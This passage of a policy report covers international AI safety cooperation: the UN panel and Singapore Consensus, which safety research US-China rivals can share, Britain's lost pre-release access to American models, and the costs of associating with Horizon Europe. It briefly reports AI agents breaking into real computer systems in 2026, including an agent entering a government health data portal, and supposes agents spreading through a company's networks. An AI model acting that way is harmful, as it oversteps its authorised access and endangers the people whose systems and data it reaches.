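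The aircraft comparison is only partly convincing. Aviation regulators can ground an unsafe plane, and governments investigate crashes, so manufacturers have strong reasons to cooperate. Most AI developers face nothing comparable, and the participants themselves call for stronger incentives and accountability. They show that competitors could share some safety knowledge with little harm to themselves, but not that they will. It can also be hard to tell whether knowledge from a particular test is harmless or sensitive.

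### Chinese and Western scientists outside official channels

China has no institute in the Network, so Chinese and Western scientists cooperate mostly through processes like these. The Singapore committee included Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou Bowen from Chinese institutions, alongside Stuart Russell and Dawn Song from Berkeley. Yao, Zhang and Russell were also senior advisers on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. These contacts can continue during a dispute between governments because no government has to approve each conversation.

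Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a November 2026 report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Contributors came from Huawei, Tencent, the British Standards Institution and the French group SaferAI. The report used public information to assess how well prepared 24 countries were to manage the risks of advanced AI. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report recommends coordinating incident reporting across countries, which is also one of the Singapore priorities.

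Neither project involved much joint research. The Beijing report's writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions and the conference, and the outside experts mostly commented or contributed material. Participants in such dialogues also can't commit anyone else. A Tsinghua professor and a Berkeley professor may agree that their countries should exchange incident reports, but their governments still have to set up the exchange.

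### Does agreement lead to research?

A government can welcome all three documents without paying for anything. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel summarise existing research. The Singapore participants named studies worth running, but could only "hope" that their list would inform funding. A year after the first Singapore meeting, they found that investment in AI capabilities was still outpacing work on safety. They also judged that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. Another agreed list of research topics would do little to prevent such incidents.

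Writing and reviewing these documents also takes up the time of experts who could be doing safety research, and the three processes draw on many of the same people.

Supporters answer that governments cannot agree on rules until they agree on facts. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific assessments can lead to collective action when scientists find them credible and governments consider them legitimate. Oweke cites climate change and biodiversity as examples. The climate case partly supports this. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990 and governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992, but global emissions continued to rise for decades.

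There is less evidence from AI. On the day the UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face incident, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human direction. Guterres noted their call to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify that countries meet them. However, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister led that effort, and diplomats had probably settled most of the text before the brief came out. The incident itself may have prompted both the brief and the declaration.

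The clearest benefit so far is that the documents build on each other. The Singapore participants started from the evidence in the International AI Safety Report and turned it into research topics, some specific enough for a funder to issue a call for proposals. Countries that don't trust each other's testers probably need shared evidence to reach agreements, but that evidence will lead to little research unless a government funds the work. The Singapore list would be the easiest place to start funding.

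### What happens if the host or funder withdraws

Scientists control the text in all three processes, but governments decide whether the work happens. Natorski finds the same pattern across AI diplomacy, where states make the final decisions even when scientists and companies take part.

| Process | Set up by | Run by | Main support | Next decision on its future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Governments at Bletchley, 2023 | UK AI Security Institute and Mila | UK government | No fixed date |
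| UN panel | UN General Assembly, 2025 | UN digital office | Germany, Japan, Spain, Omidyar Network Fund, UN staff time | Possible Assembly review in the session starting September 2027 |
| Singapore Consensus | Singapore government, 2025 | Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and two non-profits | Singapore government | Whether Singapore calls another meeting |

If the UK withdrew, the International AI Safety Report would lose most of its secretariat. It could survive, because Mila already has staff who know the process, and the British government publishes the text under an open licence, so a new host could update the last edition without starting again. A long gap would also affect the other two processes, since both draw on the report.

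No single country can close the UN panel. The United States voted against appointing its members, but the panel began work three weeks later, and the members' terms run until February 2029 even if some governments lose interest. However, the panel could run short of money long before then. Without its donors it would still exist in law, with whatever staff the UN could spare, but it would probably meet and publish less. The United States is the largest contributor to the UN's regular budget, so it could weaken the panel by paying late, without making any decision about AI.

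The Singapore Consensus would be the easiest to stop, because nobody would have to leave or repeal anything. If Singapore did not call another meeting, the 2026 text would stay online and slowly go out of date. The non-profits in the secretariat could organise a successor, but they would need a place where Chinese and American companies are both willing to send people. China is building up its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. An American government that objected to a UN panel is unlikely to send its officials to that organization.

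## What stops countries from sharing AI safety research?

The US and China limit what they research together because each worries that joint work will help the other build stronger AI. The same rivalry would keep American officials away from a Chinese-led AI organization. America's allies have a different problem. Britain wants to test new models before their release, but American companies own most of those models, and the US government can stop the companies from sharing them.

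### Why rivals cooperate at all

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines why rival countries have worked together on dangerous technology before, and which kinds of AI safety research a country could safely share with a rival.

Some risks are too big for one country to manage. For example, the United States and China agreed in November 2024 that humans would keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

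A country may also share safety technology with a rival because it benefits if the rival uses it. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

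Rivals sometimes cooperate to avoid misreading each other. Members of the Open Skies Treaty, for example, let each other fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory. Others cooperate to share costs that none of them wants to pay alone, as with the International Space Station and the ITER fusion reactor. Sharing the cost doesn't guarantee results, as ITER is about nine years behind schedule.

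Researchers need much less persuading than governments to work with other countries. American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than scientists from any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook the UK as the most common country for Americans' foreign co-authors on AI safety papers. Most American AI safety papers still have no foreign co-author.

Universities already typically require researchers to check a foreign partner against sanctions lists, look for military links, and see whether the technology is on an export control list. These checks show who the partner is and roughly what the subject is, but not whether a particular piece of AI safety research would help the partner build something dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues try to address that question.

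### Four risks and four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues consider four ways that joint safety research could go wrong. One is that it could make AI more capable in general, because some safety methods also make the product better. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers the raters prefer. This can make a chatbot more useful as well as less harmful.

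The work could also help one partner more than the other, which matters most to the country in the lead. It could expose secrets unrelated to AI. For example, researchers studying how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure may need to know where that infrastructure is weak. Finally, a partner could use the project to do damage, perhaps by hiding a backdoor (a secret means of access) in shared software.

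They then consider these risks in four areas of research. Verification means finding ways to confirm a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. Protocols are written procedures, such as a common format for reporting accidents. Infrastructure is the shared software and computers that researchers use. Evaluations are tests of AI systems.

| Area | Makes AI more capable? | Helps a rival catch up? | Exposes secrets? | Lets a partner do damage? |
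|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely, if it only confirms a claim | Little, if both sides already know the facts they are checking | Possibly chip designs or data center security | Yes, a hidden flaw could let a partner fake compliance |
| Protocols | No, they write down what people already know | Very little | Not if partners avoid national security topics | Not directly, but a partner can steer the rules in its own favor |
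| Infrastructure | Possibly, since the same tools can serve other AI work | Possibly, but partners would probably notice | Possibly, if it builds on national systems | Yes, by tampering or by misusing the computers |
| Evaluations | Only indirectly, when developers train to beat a test | Yes, through methods for getting the best out of a model | Yes for hacking or weapons, not for bias | Yes, if partners get access to models and test systems |

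Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. They don't tell governments to avoid the harder areas, where some topics are fairly safe. For instance, two rivals could study why test scores are unreliable without showing each other any questions about weapons.

The ranking seems right, but it covers only risk. Bucknall and colleagues deliberately did not assess how useful each area would be, and the safest topics may not be the most useful. Governments badly want to know, for example, whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, but that question belongs to evaluations, where sharing is hardest.

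America's allies have worked in the opposite order. They worry less about helping each other, so they could start with the riskier work. The Network began with evaluations, which it ran on testing software that two of its members had built.

### An example: checking how much computing power a country used

If the United States and China agreed to tell each other before training any model that needs more than a certain amount of computing power, each would want to check that the other was keeping its word. Their engineers might therefore develop a method together, such as a device attached to the chips or inspections of data centers. A government is also more likely to trust a method that its own engineers helped design.

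The project would probably not make AI more capable, because counting the calculations in a training run does not improve the resulting model.

Whether monitoring AI development would help a rival catch up depends on how much the method reveals. The Open Skies Treaty handles a similar problem well by allowing observation planes to carry only approved sensors with a fixed resolution. The country being observed can also inspect the plane first or insist on supplying its own. The equivalent for AI would be a device that reports the total computing used and nothing about the model's design.

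The hardest part of sharing this research is protecting secrets. Engineers may need detailed knowledge of a chip to build a reliable meter into it, and governments would not want to share those details. Inspectors visiting a data center would also see its security systems. Some proposed devices don't require any knowledge of the chip they measure, which would avoid part of the problem.

The last risk is that one side hides a flaw in the device and then uses it to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the technology in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. This would work better for some devices than others, since some flaws are much easier to hide.

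So the project looks safe on the first risk, and careful design could reduce the other three. But the technology was still at an early stage in 2025, and the device would have to resist tampering. Good design also can't stop a government from leaving an agreement. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, and Russia left in 2021.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have worked together far less than their scientists have. AI was first on the agenda of a meeting between the two presidents in 2023, and officials held a dialogue dedicated to it in Geneva in May 2024. The next official talks were planned for September 2026, and the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described them as the first under the Trump administration.

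The new talks grew out of Donald Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, when he and Xi Jinping discussed AI. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, published a commentary soon afterward calling the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

Xi then visited Washington in late September, where the two presidents set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House announcement, which promised another exchange by November. The announcement uses the term "super intelligence" because Trump dislikes the word "artificial".

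The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would share testing methods and set up a direct line for alerts about serious incidents. He was speaking shortly before their third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen.

It is unclear what the meeting between Xi and Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November achieved. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication about AI risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it doesn't mention testing methods. The next day Bessent said that the two leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. That would be an important commitment, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control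 of military SI* found it in none of the written statements from the talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that officers under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions must stay with people.

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between coordination, where countries pursue the same goal separately, and collaboration, where they work on it together. So far the United States and China are coordinating at most, since neither government has announced funding, staff or a project for joint research.

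The incident channel is the most promising part, because protocols are the easier area for cooperation. It will need a common definition of an AI incident, a rule for how serious an incident must be before one side calls the other, and a list of what to report. If a group of AI agents broke into a company's systems and started spreading, a phone call could help the other country protect its networks and keep it from mistaking an accident for an attack.

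Sharing testing methods is harder to judge. Many are already public, and anyone in China can download Britain's main testing software or read the American guidance on automated tests. A private exchange would add something if officials discussed results or unpublished methods, but those methods are often the sensitive ones, such as techniques for finding out the most a model can do.

### Should the country in the lead share anything?

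Trump argued against cooperation in September, just after agreeing to the incident channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He said the United States was ahead by a year or more and that China wanted to stop American progress.

Countries have some reason to be wary of sharing safety research. A country that is ahead has more to lose from an exchange, since its methods are likely to be better. A good test for a dangerous ability could also help a government build a model with that ability. And a government can use talks about risk to slow a competitor down.

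Chinese state media and commentators voiced a similar suspicion, saying that Washington had asked for the talks because it was afraid of falling behind (Asia Times, 2026). If each side thinks the other wants to talk only because it is losing, an offer of joint research may make both more suspicious.

The Singapore Consensus argues that agreeing on research priorities and sharing many of the findings helps everyone at "little to no competitive cost". This is too sweeping, because it cites Bucknall and colleagues in support, who found that the cost depends heavily on the topic. Yoshua Bengio and Ben Bucknall worked on both texts.

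The permissive action links are a better argument for cooperation. The United States shared them because it would have suffered from a Soviet accident, and the same reasoning could apply to AI. Bessent says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models and that America's technological lead is the best defense. A lead may help American companies protect their customers, but it doesn't make the Chinese models safer. If American researchers found a cheap way to make any model harder to misuse, the United States would gain if Chinese developers adopted it.

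Trump objects to opening up American technology, but many forms of safety cooperation don't require that. The argument against sharing is strong for chip designs, weapons tests and techniques that draw more capability out of a model, but weak for incident reports and common definitions, which reveal little about how either side builds its AI.

The US government seems to be taking roughly this approach. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Washington is willing to talk about accidents, but it is also trying to slow China down. The limits will probably make some joint research harder, because Chinese and American engineers can't easily run the same experiments on very different chips.

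### How Britain lost its early look at American models

The UK has the opposite problem. It is a close ally that wants to share more, and it has one of the best-funded AI testing bodies in the world, but no leading AI developer is British.

Companies voluntarily let the UK AI Security Institute test their models before release. The institute cannot legally require them to do so without a new law, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Even so, voluntary access worked well for most of the institute's first three years, and its testers found dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models.

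The first warning came in June 2026, when the US government used export controls against Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude and Mythos models. These rules stop companies from sending certain goods or technology abroad without permission, and governments have long applied them to weapons and advanced chips. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI also initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

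An executive order that same month had described early government access to new models as voluntary and ruled out any licensing requirement. Lawfare nevertheless calls the result a licensing system in practice. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes the action against Anthropic as a ban on releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Such a ban would also cover testers working for friendly governments.

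In September the British institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had told the institute nobody outside the United States had access to its new Mythos 5.1 model. In April the institute had been the only government body outside the United States to test an earlier version of Mythos. De Zoete added that the institute was still testing some of the most capable models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

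The likely reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 came out on 24 September. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* summarizes a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their newest models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said that this was the policy for every new frontier model, and that the government wanted to secure American systems before letting partners see the models. A British official later confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Nobody has shown that the request was why Anthropic withheld the model, but the timing fits, as does the company's explanation that the model was available only to a set of American organizations.

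The American reason has some merit. AI agents had broken into several real computer systems during 2026, and the day before Politico published its story, Australian officials revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal in June. A government that expects a new model to be good at hacking has cause to fix its own systems before more people can use the model. But foreign testers might find weaknesses that the Americans miss, and a delay gives them less time to look before release.

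The timing was awkward for Britain's government. Earlier that week, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had been in New York for the UN General Assembly, promoting the institute as a leader in AI safety. On the day the story broke, Trump welcomed Xi to Washington, where the two presidents agreed to set up their incident channel, which would let China and the US talk about AI accidents. Britain, one of America's closest allies, was meanwhile losing its early access to new models.

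Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while the White House request had reportedly covered OpenAI and Anthropic, so it was unclear from his statement whether the institute had tested Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

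### Why no research agreement prevents this

The UK already had agreements with the United States when this happened, but they did not help because the agreements were between governments and the models belong to companies.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not sign the 2024 memorandum between the British and American governments. They have separate, voluntary arrangements with the British institute. The White House is not a party to those arrangements, so it broke no promise when it asked the companies to wait, and the companies broke no law by agreeing.

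Joining the Network doesn't give an institute access to leading commercial models either. Its members promise to share research and testing practices, but they don't own those models, so they can't promise to share them. An institute that could test only open-weight models would see new dangers months after they first appeared.

CERN's members jointly own its particle accelerators, so no member's government can tell the laboratory to lock out the others' scientists. The closest equivalent in AI would be for countries to build a leading model together, which would cost far more than testing one.

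A cheaper solution would be an agreement in which the company promises access, the US government promises not to block it without good reason, and the foreign institute promises to keep the model secure. The US government would probably insist on an exception for national security, but the agreement could still set a deadline for its review, such as two weeks, after which the foreign testers could start. The testers could then plan for a delay instead of facing an unpredictable ban.

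The UK could also pass a law requiring companies to submit models for testing before they sell them in Britain. This would give the institute some bargaining power, but it wouldn't override American law. If the US imposed export controls again, a company would have to break one country's rules or keep its model out of Britain, in which case users there would lose access along with the testers.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should depend less on early access to models, partly by investing in verification, which Bucknall and colleagues consider relatively safe for rivals to cooperate on. Britain could be useful there because it isn't one of the two AI superpowers, and it could do much of the research without waiting for permission to test the newest model. Verification makes sense as a second line of work, but it doesn't replace early testing, because a method for checking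 a company's claims about a model can't find a danger that the company hasn't noticed.

### What evaluators should publish and what they should keep back

Even testers who have access to a model can't always share everything they learn. The Canadian institute argues for publishing as much as possible, with a rule for exceptions called selective disclosure. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, evaluators should clearly state a test's purpose and methods but withhold data sets about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, data sets about hacking, and details of how testers got past a model's safeguards.

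An institute that tests whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon could publish the aim of the test, the number of questions, the model's version and settings, and the grading method, but withhold the questions and answers. Readers would learn how seriously to take the result without learning any of the chemistry involved.

Publishing a test's questions online can also ruin the test, even when the questions are harmless, because they can end up in the training data of new models.

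But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders who see only a summary can't compare code and transcripts the way the teams in the Network's 2024 pilot did. The problem is worst in research on weapons and hacking, where a wrong result would matter most.

Institutes can partly get around this by sharing the withheld material privately with partners they trust. Deciding which partners to trust is difficult, since a channel such as Five Eyes leaves out most of the Network.

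Bucknall and colleagues point to a technical alternative. Early experiments suggest that one institute could run another's test in a secure computing environment without seeing the questions. Two institutes that don't fully trust each other could then check each other's results. This would not help a country that has no access to the model.

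## How does a country outside the EU join its research programme, and what does it pay?

Unlike the Network, the EU's research programme charges its partners and funds their scientists. A non-EU country joins through a binding agreement called association, which costs an economy the size of Britain's around £2 billion a year. The EU-UK agreement shows in detail how two sides that did not fully trust each other settled on a price.

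### What the programme funds

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, runs from 2021 to 2027 and has a budget of €93.5 billion. Universities UK's *Realising our potential* (2026) describes it as the world's largest collaborative funding programme for research and innovation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, runs it by publishing calls for proposals, each with a topic, a budget and a deadline. Since 2021 the programme has put €61 billion into grants for nearly 23,000 projects, according to The Brussels Times' *Horizon Europe gains €500m boost as EU expands research agenda*.

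The programme has three pillars. Pillar I, Excellent Science, mostly backs individual researchers, through the European Research Council and through the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, which pay for training and career development. Pillar II pays teams from several countries to work together on subjects such as health, climate, energy, space and digital technology. It has €52.4 billion, more than half the programme's budget. Pillar III, Innovative Europe, helps turn research into products. Its main body, the European Innovation Council (EIC), gives grants and also buys shares in some companies.

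None of the pillars is devoted to AI, so AI researchers have to look for suitable calls across all three. One of the EIC's topics for 2026 is reasoning and planning "towards trustworthy Cognitive AI Systems", with grants of up to €4 million, according to Wired-Gov's *Call for applications* (2025). In Pillar II, a set of cybersecurity calls worth €71.8 million opens in March 2027, and techUK's *Horizon Europe* lists AI for cybersecurity among the topics. The EIC topic is closer to AI safety research, but it illustrates the problem that Bucknall and colleagues raised about rivals, because a project that makes an AI system reason more reliably also makes it more capable.

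### What association adds

A laboratory can often join a Horizon Europe project without its country being associated. The European Commission's *List of Participating Countries in Horizon Europe* (2026) says that most calls are open to the whole world, but the EU funds only some participants. Researchers in more than 100 low- and middle-income countries qualify for funding automatically. Those in richer countries usually have to fund themselves, unless the call names their country or the Commission decides that they are essential to the project. An American AI laboratory could take part in a European project, but it would normally pay its own costs.

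Association lets a country's researchers receive EU funding directly and lead projects. Leading matters because the coordinator usually assembles the team and has the most say over what it studies. Protocol I, a set of detailed terms in the UK Government's published text of the 2023 decision on British membership, adds some smaller rights. British organisations own the results of their projects on the same terms as EU ones, and can work with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. In return, EU organisations may join equivalent British programmes, subject to British rules.

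Association does not give a country a vote. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt the law behind each programme, and associated countries sit in neither. British representatives on the board of the Joint Research Centre are only observers, though they can speak and see the documents that concern them. A CERN member, by contrast, has a vote on how the laboratory is run.

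The UK and the EU have a joint committee that oversees the agreement and meets to discuss problems. The committee can also amend Protocol I without reopening the wider trade agreement, as it did in HM Treasury's *Decision No 1/2026 of the Specialised Committee on Participation in Union Programmes* (2026). This makes small fixes much easier, since neither side has to risk renegotiating the rest of the trade agreement.

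### Who has joined

Association began as an arrangement for a handful of the EU's neighbours. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes it as turning into a global network, with partners as far away as New Zealand. The newer and more distant partners have mostly joined Pillar II alone.

| Scope | Countries, as of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Whole programme | Albania, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Egypt, Faroe Islands, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Kosovo, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, Serbia, Switzerland, Tunisia, Türkiye, Ukraine |
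| Whole programme except the EIC's investment fund | United Kingdom |
| Pillar II | Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea |
| Pillar II, signed but not yet in force | Australia |
| Pillar II, negotiated but not yet signed | India |

Countries in Pillar II can still take part in the areas of the other pillars that are open to everyone (European Commission, *Japan officially joins Horizon Europe*). Their researchers can apply for a Marie Skłodowska-Curie grant, for example.

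India's deal is the newest. Exploratory talks began in February 2026. In June the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations for an agreement* (2026) gave the Commission permission to negotiate an agreement covering only Pillar II. Formal talks started in July and ended on 6 November. According to the Hindustan Times, the Commission expects India's association to begin in January 2027, once both sides have signed and completed their own procedures.

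That leaves India one year of a seven-year programme. Australia, which signed on 12 November, is in much the same position. The Brussels Times' *Australia joins Horizon Europe, gaining access to €52b for collaborative research* reports that it will formally join only in mid-2027, after its parliament has examined the agreement. Neither country would gain much from one year of grants, so both are probably thinking of the next programme, which starts in 2028.

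The EU often lets researchers apply before their country's agreement to join is finished. Under these transitional arrangements, the Commission treats applicants as if their country had already joined. Australian teams, for example, can apply from January 2027. This helps avoid losing a year, but applicants bear the risk that the agreement never takes effect. Morocco had transitional status by January 2023 and still had no agreement in force in July 2026.

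Even the EU's closest partners needed such arrangements at the start of Horizon Europe, because a country can't negotiate its association until the EU has adopted the programme's law. According to the Commission's record of changes to its list, the agreements with Norway and Iceland had taken effect by October 2021, nine months into the programme, and Ukraine's by July 2022.

Most of the governments in the Network are in Horizon Europe or close to it. France is an EU member, and Canada, Japan, South Korea and the UK are associated. Australia has signed an association agreement. Kenyan researchers qualify for funding automatically. CEPS expected Singapore to join, although Science|Business, a news service on European research policy, reports that the talks drew criticism because partners are supposed to respect human rights and have democratic institutions. That leaves the United States as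 the only Network member whose researchers have no regular route to funding. The EU could therefore fund joint work by most of the Network's countries under existing rules if it published a suitable call.

### How the EU calculates the payment

The main part of the UK's payment is the operational contribution. The Commission takes the EU's budget for Horizon Europe that year, including running costs, and adds money that the EU assigned to research from its pandemic recovery fund. It multiplies the total by a contribution key, which is the size of the British economy relative to the EU's. If the British economy were a sixth the size of the EU's and the total were €12 billion, the UK would owe €2 billion. The UK also pays a participation fee towards administration, which Science|Business describes as small.

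The formula does not depend on how good British scientists are or how many of them apply, so it is hard to argue about. The European Commission's *Specialised Committee on Participation in Union Programmes* (2025), the minutes of the joint committee's December 2025 meeting, records that the UK paid on time that year, under a contribution key that officials had slightly revised to match newer statistics.

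The real sums are close to the example. In June 2026 the British minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the government had set aside £2.1 billion for that financial year (Parallel Parliament, *Horizon Europe*, 2026). The money covers Horizon Europe, the EU's Earth observation programme Copernicus, and the guarantee, under which the British government pays for some EU grants that the EU can't pay to British winners.

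When the UK was an EU member, it paid into the EU's general budget, and no rule linked that payment to the research grants it won. British scientists won far more from the research programmes than the UK's share of the cost, which offset part of the UK's net loss on the EU budget as a whole. As an associated country, the UK pays for the programme separately. The EU did not want a rich non-member to get more out of the programme than it paid in, and the UK worried that it would have to pay according to the size of its economy even if its researchers won little funding.

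The agreement deals with both worries through correction mechanisms, which adjust the payment when grants and contributions drift too far apart.

### When British teams win too little

The rule protecting the UK if it won too little funding took longest to settle. The 2020 trade agreement already gave the UK some protection, but it was vague. According to EUbusiness, the UK could take the matter to the joint committee if it paid in over 12 per cent more than it got back. Above 16 per cent, the agreement provided only for "further measures" and some adjustment of later payments. British negotiators wanted a guarantee and got one in Protocol I. According to the protocol, the UK needed special treatment because its researchers had missed the first three years of the programme and so were likely to win much less than usual at first.

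The Commission first calculates how much British teams should have won, called the matching share. It works out what fraction of that year's spending went to competitive grants and multiplies the UK's contribution by that fraction. Comparing grants with the whole contribution would be unfair, because part of every country's money goes on things nobody competes for, such as administration, prizes and payments to international organisations.

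Suppose the UK's operational contribution for a year is €2,000 million, and 90 per cent of the programme's spending goes to competitive grants. The matching share is then €1,800 million. If British teams win €1,300 million in grants, they are €500 million short of that share.

The UK has to bear part of that shortfall itself, up to 16 per cent of its operational contribution. Here that is 16 per cent of 2,000, or €320 million. The Commission takes the rest off a later payment:

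Reduction = (matching share − grants won) − 16% of the operational contribution

Reduction = (1,800 − 1,300) − 320 = €180 million

The reduction applies to the payment two years later, so if the weak year were 2024, the UK would pay €180 million less in 2026. The delay gives the Commission time to collect the data, because it counts grants against the budget that funded them and uses records from the weak year and the year after.

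| | Weak year | Middling year | Strong year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational contribution (€ million) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Matching share | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Grants won | 1,300 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Difference | −500 | −200 | +200 |
| Threshold | 320 | 320 | 160 |
| Effect on the UK's payment | Falls by 180 two years later | None | Rises, if the next year is as strong |

In the weak year, the UK pays €1,820 million and receives €1,300 million in grants, a gap of €520 million, or 26 per cent of the contribution. That is more than the 16 per cent that officials and newspapers quoted when the two sides announced the deal, because the cap covers only the part of the contribution that matches competitive grants. The other €200 million is the UK's share of the programme's other spending. Some of that spending benefits the UK too, but a finance ministry cannot count on getting back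 84 per cent of what it pays.

Protocol I also defines what counts as a British grant. In a project with partners in several countries, only the British partners' share counts, whoever leads it. If a team in Leeds gets €1 million of a €5 million project and partners in the EU get the rest, the UK's total goes up by €1 million, whether the project is led from Leeds or Lyon.

### Why the rules are lopsided

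The other rule makes the UK pay more if its researchers win too much funding. According to EUbusiness, it applies when their funding exceeds the UK's contribution by 8 per cent over two successive years. On a contribution of €2,000 million, that is €160 million, half the shortfall the UK must absorb before it gets any money back.

In the table's strong year, British teams win €200 million more than their matching share. If they do it again the following year, the UK's contribution goes up. The two-year requirement softens the rule a little, because one strong year doesn't raise the contribution, while one bad year is enough to reduce it. But over a full programme the arrangement still favours the EU, because the UK can lose up to 16 per cent every year without compensation and can't keep gains of more than about 8 per cent for long.

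Israel's agreement treats gains and losses alike, so the EU doesn't insist on this imbalance with every country. The UK had reasons to accept it. Neither side wanted to reopen the trade agreement, and a different figure would have meant more negotiation while British researchers were still shut out. Martin Smith of the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, told Science|Business that everyone would try to win as much as possible anyway, and that what mattered was knowing the loss had a limit.

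Smith's argument is convincing for 2024, when a weak start was almost certain and the cap mattered much more than the 8 per cent rule. It would be less convincing if the UK had fully recovered, because a country whose scientists regularly beat the average, as the UK's once did, would gain from a symmetrical rule.

Under both rules, the best a government can expect financially from association is a small profit. The case for paying therefore has to rest on benefits the formula leaves out, such as the partners British researchers work with.

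### Refunds that turn into credit

Reductions are applied after two years, so if 2026 and 2027 are weak years, the reductions would come off the 2028 and 2029 payments. But the seven-year Horizon Europe programme ends in 2027, so there will be no payments left to reduce.

Protocol I solves this by applying the reduction to the UK's contribution to "a succeeding programme in which the United Kingdom participates". Smith compared this arrangement to a voucher. If 2026 and 2027 were both like the weak year above, the UK would have €360 million in credit towards the next programme. Protocol I does not provide for a cash payment, so the UK would probably lose the credit if it did not join.

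Science|Business reported that Israel's agreement has no explicit clause of this kind. Smith welcomed the British one because it implies that both sides expect the UK to stay. The incentive is small, since even €360 million would be less than a fifth of one year's contribution in the example. It might sway a close decision in a finance ministry but could not stop a government that wanted to leave. An odd side effect is that the UK stands to lose more by not joining the next programme if British researchers do worse in the last two years.

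The first reduction, for 2024, fell due in 2026, and the British government expected one. A document its science ministry released in October 2025 showed payments to EU programmes falling in 2026–27, partly because officials assumed the mechanism would apply, according to Science|Business' *UK expects Horizon Europe contribution clawback* (2025). A Commission official replied that the data were not yet available and that any forecast was speculation. A month later, at the joint committee, the UK said it expected the corrections to have a "significant" financial effect and asked for written rules on how to make them.

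A refund for 2024 was therefore very likely, but its size is unclear. Narayan's £2.1 billion figure isn't enough to work it out, because the figure combines three kinds of spending and covers a financial year that starts in April, while the EU's budget year starts in January.

### The investment fund

The UK joined every part of Horizon Europe except the EIC Fund, which buys shares in young technology companies. The fund is part of the EIC Accelerator, which offers companies a grant, an investment or both. Under Protocol I, a British company could win the grant but not the investment.

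The UK does not pay towards the fund it can't use. Each year the Commission estimates how much the fund will invest, multiplies this by the contribution key and takes the result off the UK's bill. If the fund were due to invest €300 million and the key were a sixth, the UK would pay €50 million less. The Commission corrects the figure when it knows how much the fund actually invested.

EU officials told the joint committee in December 2025 that the exclusion from the fund may have reduced British participation in Pillar III as a whole. A start-up that needs investment more than a grant has little reason to apply to a scheme that can't invest in it.

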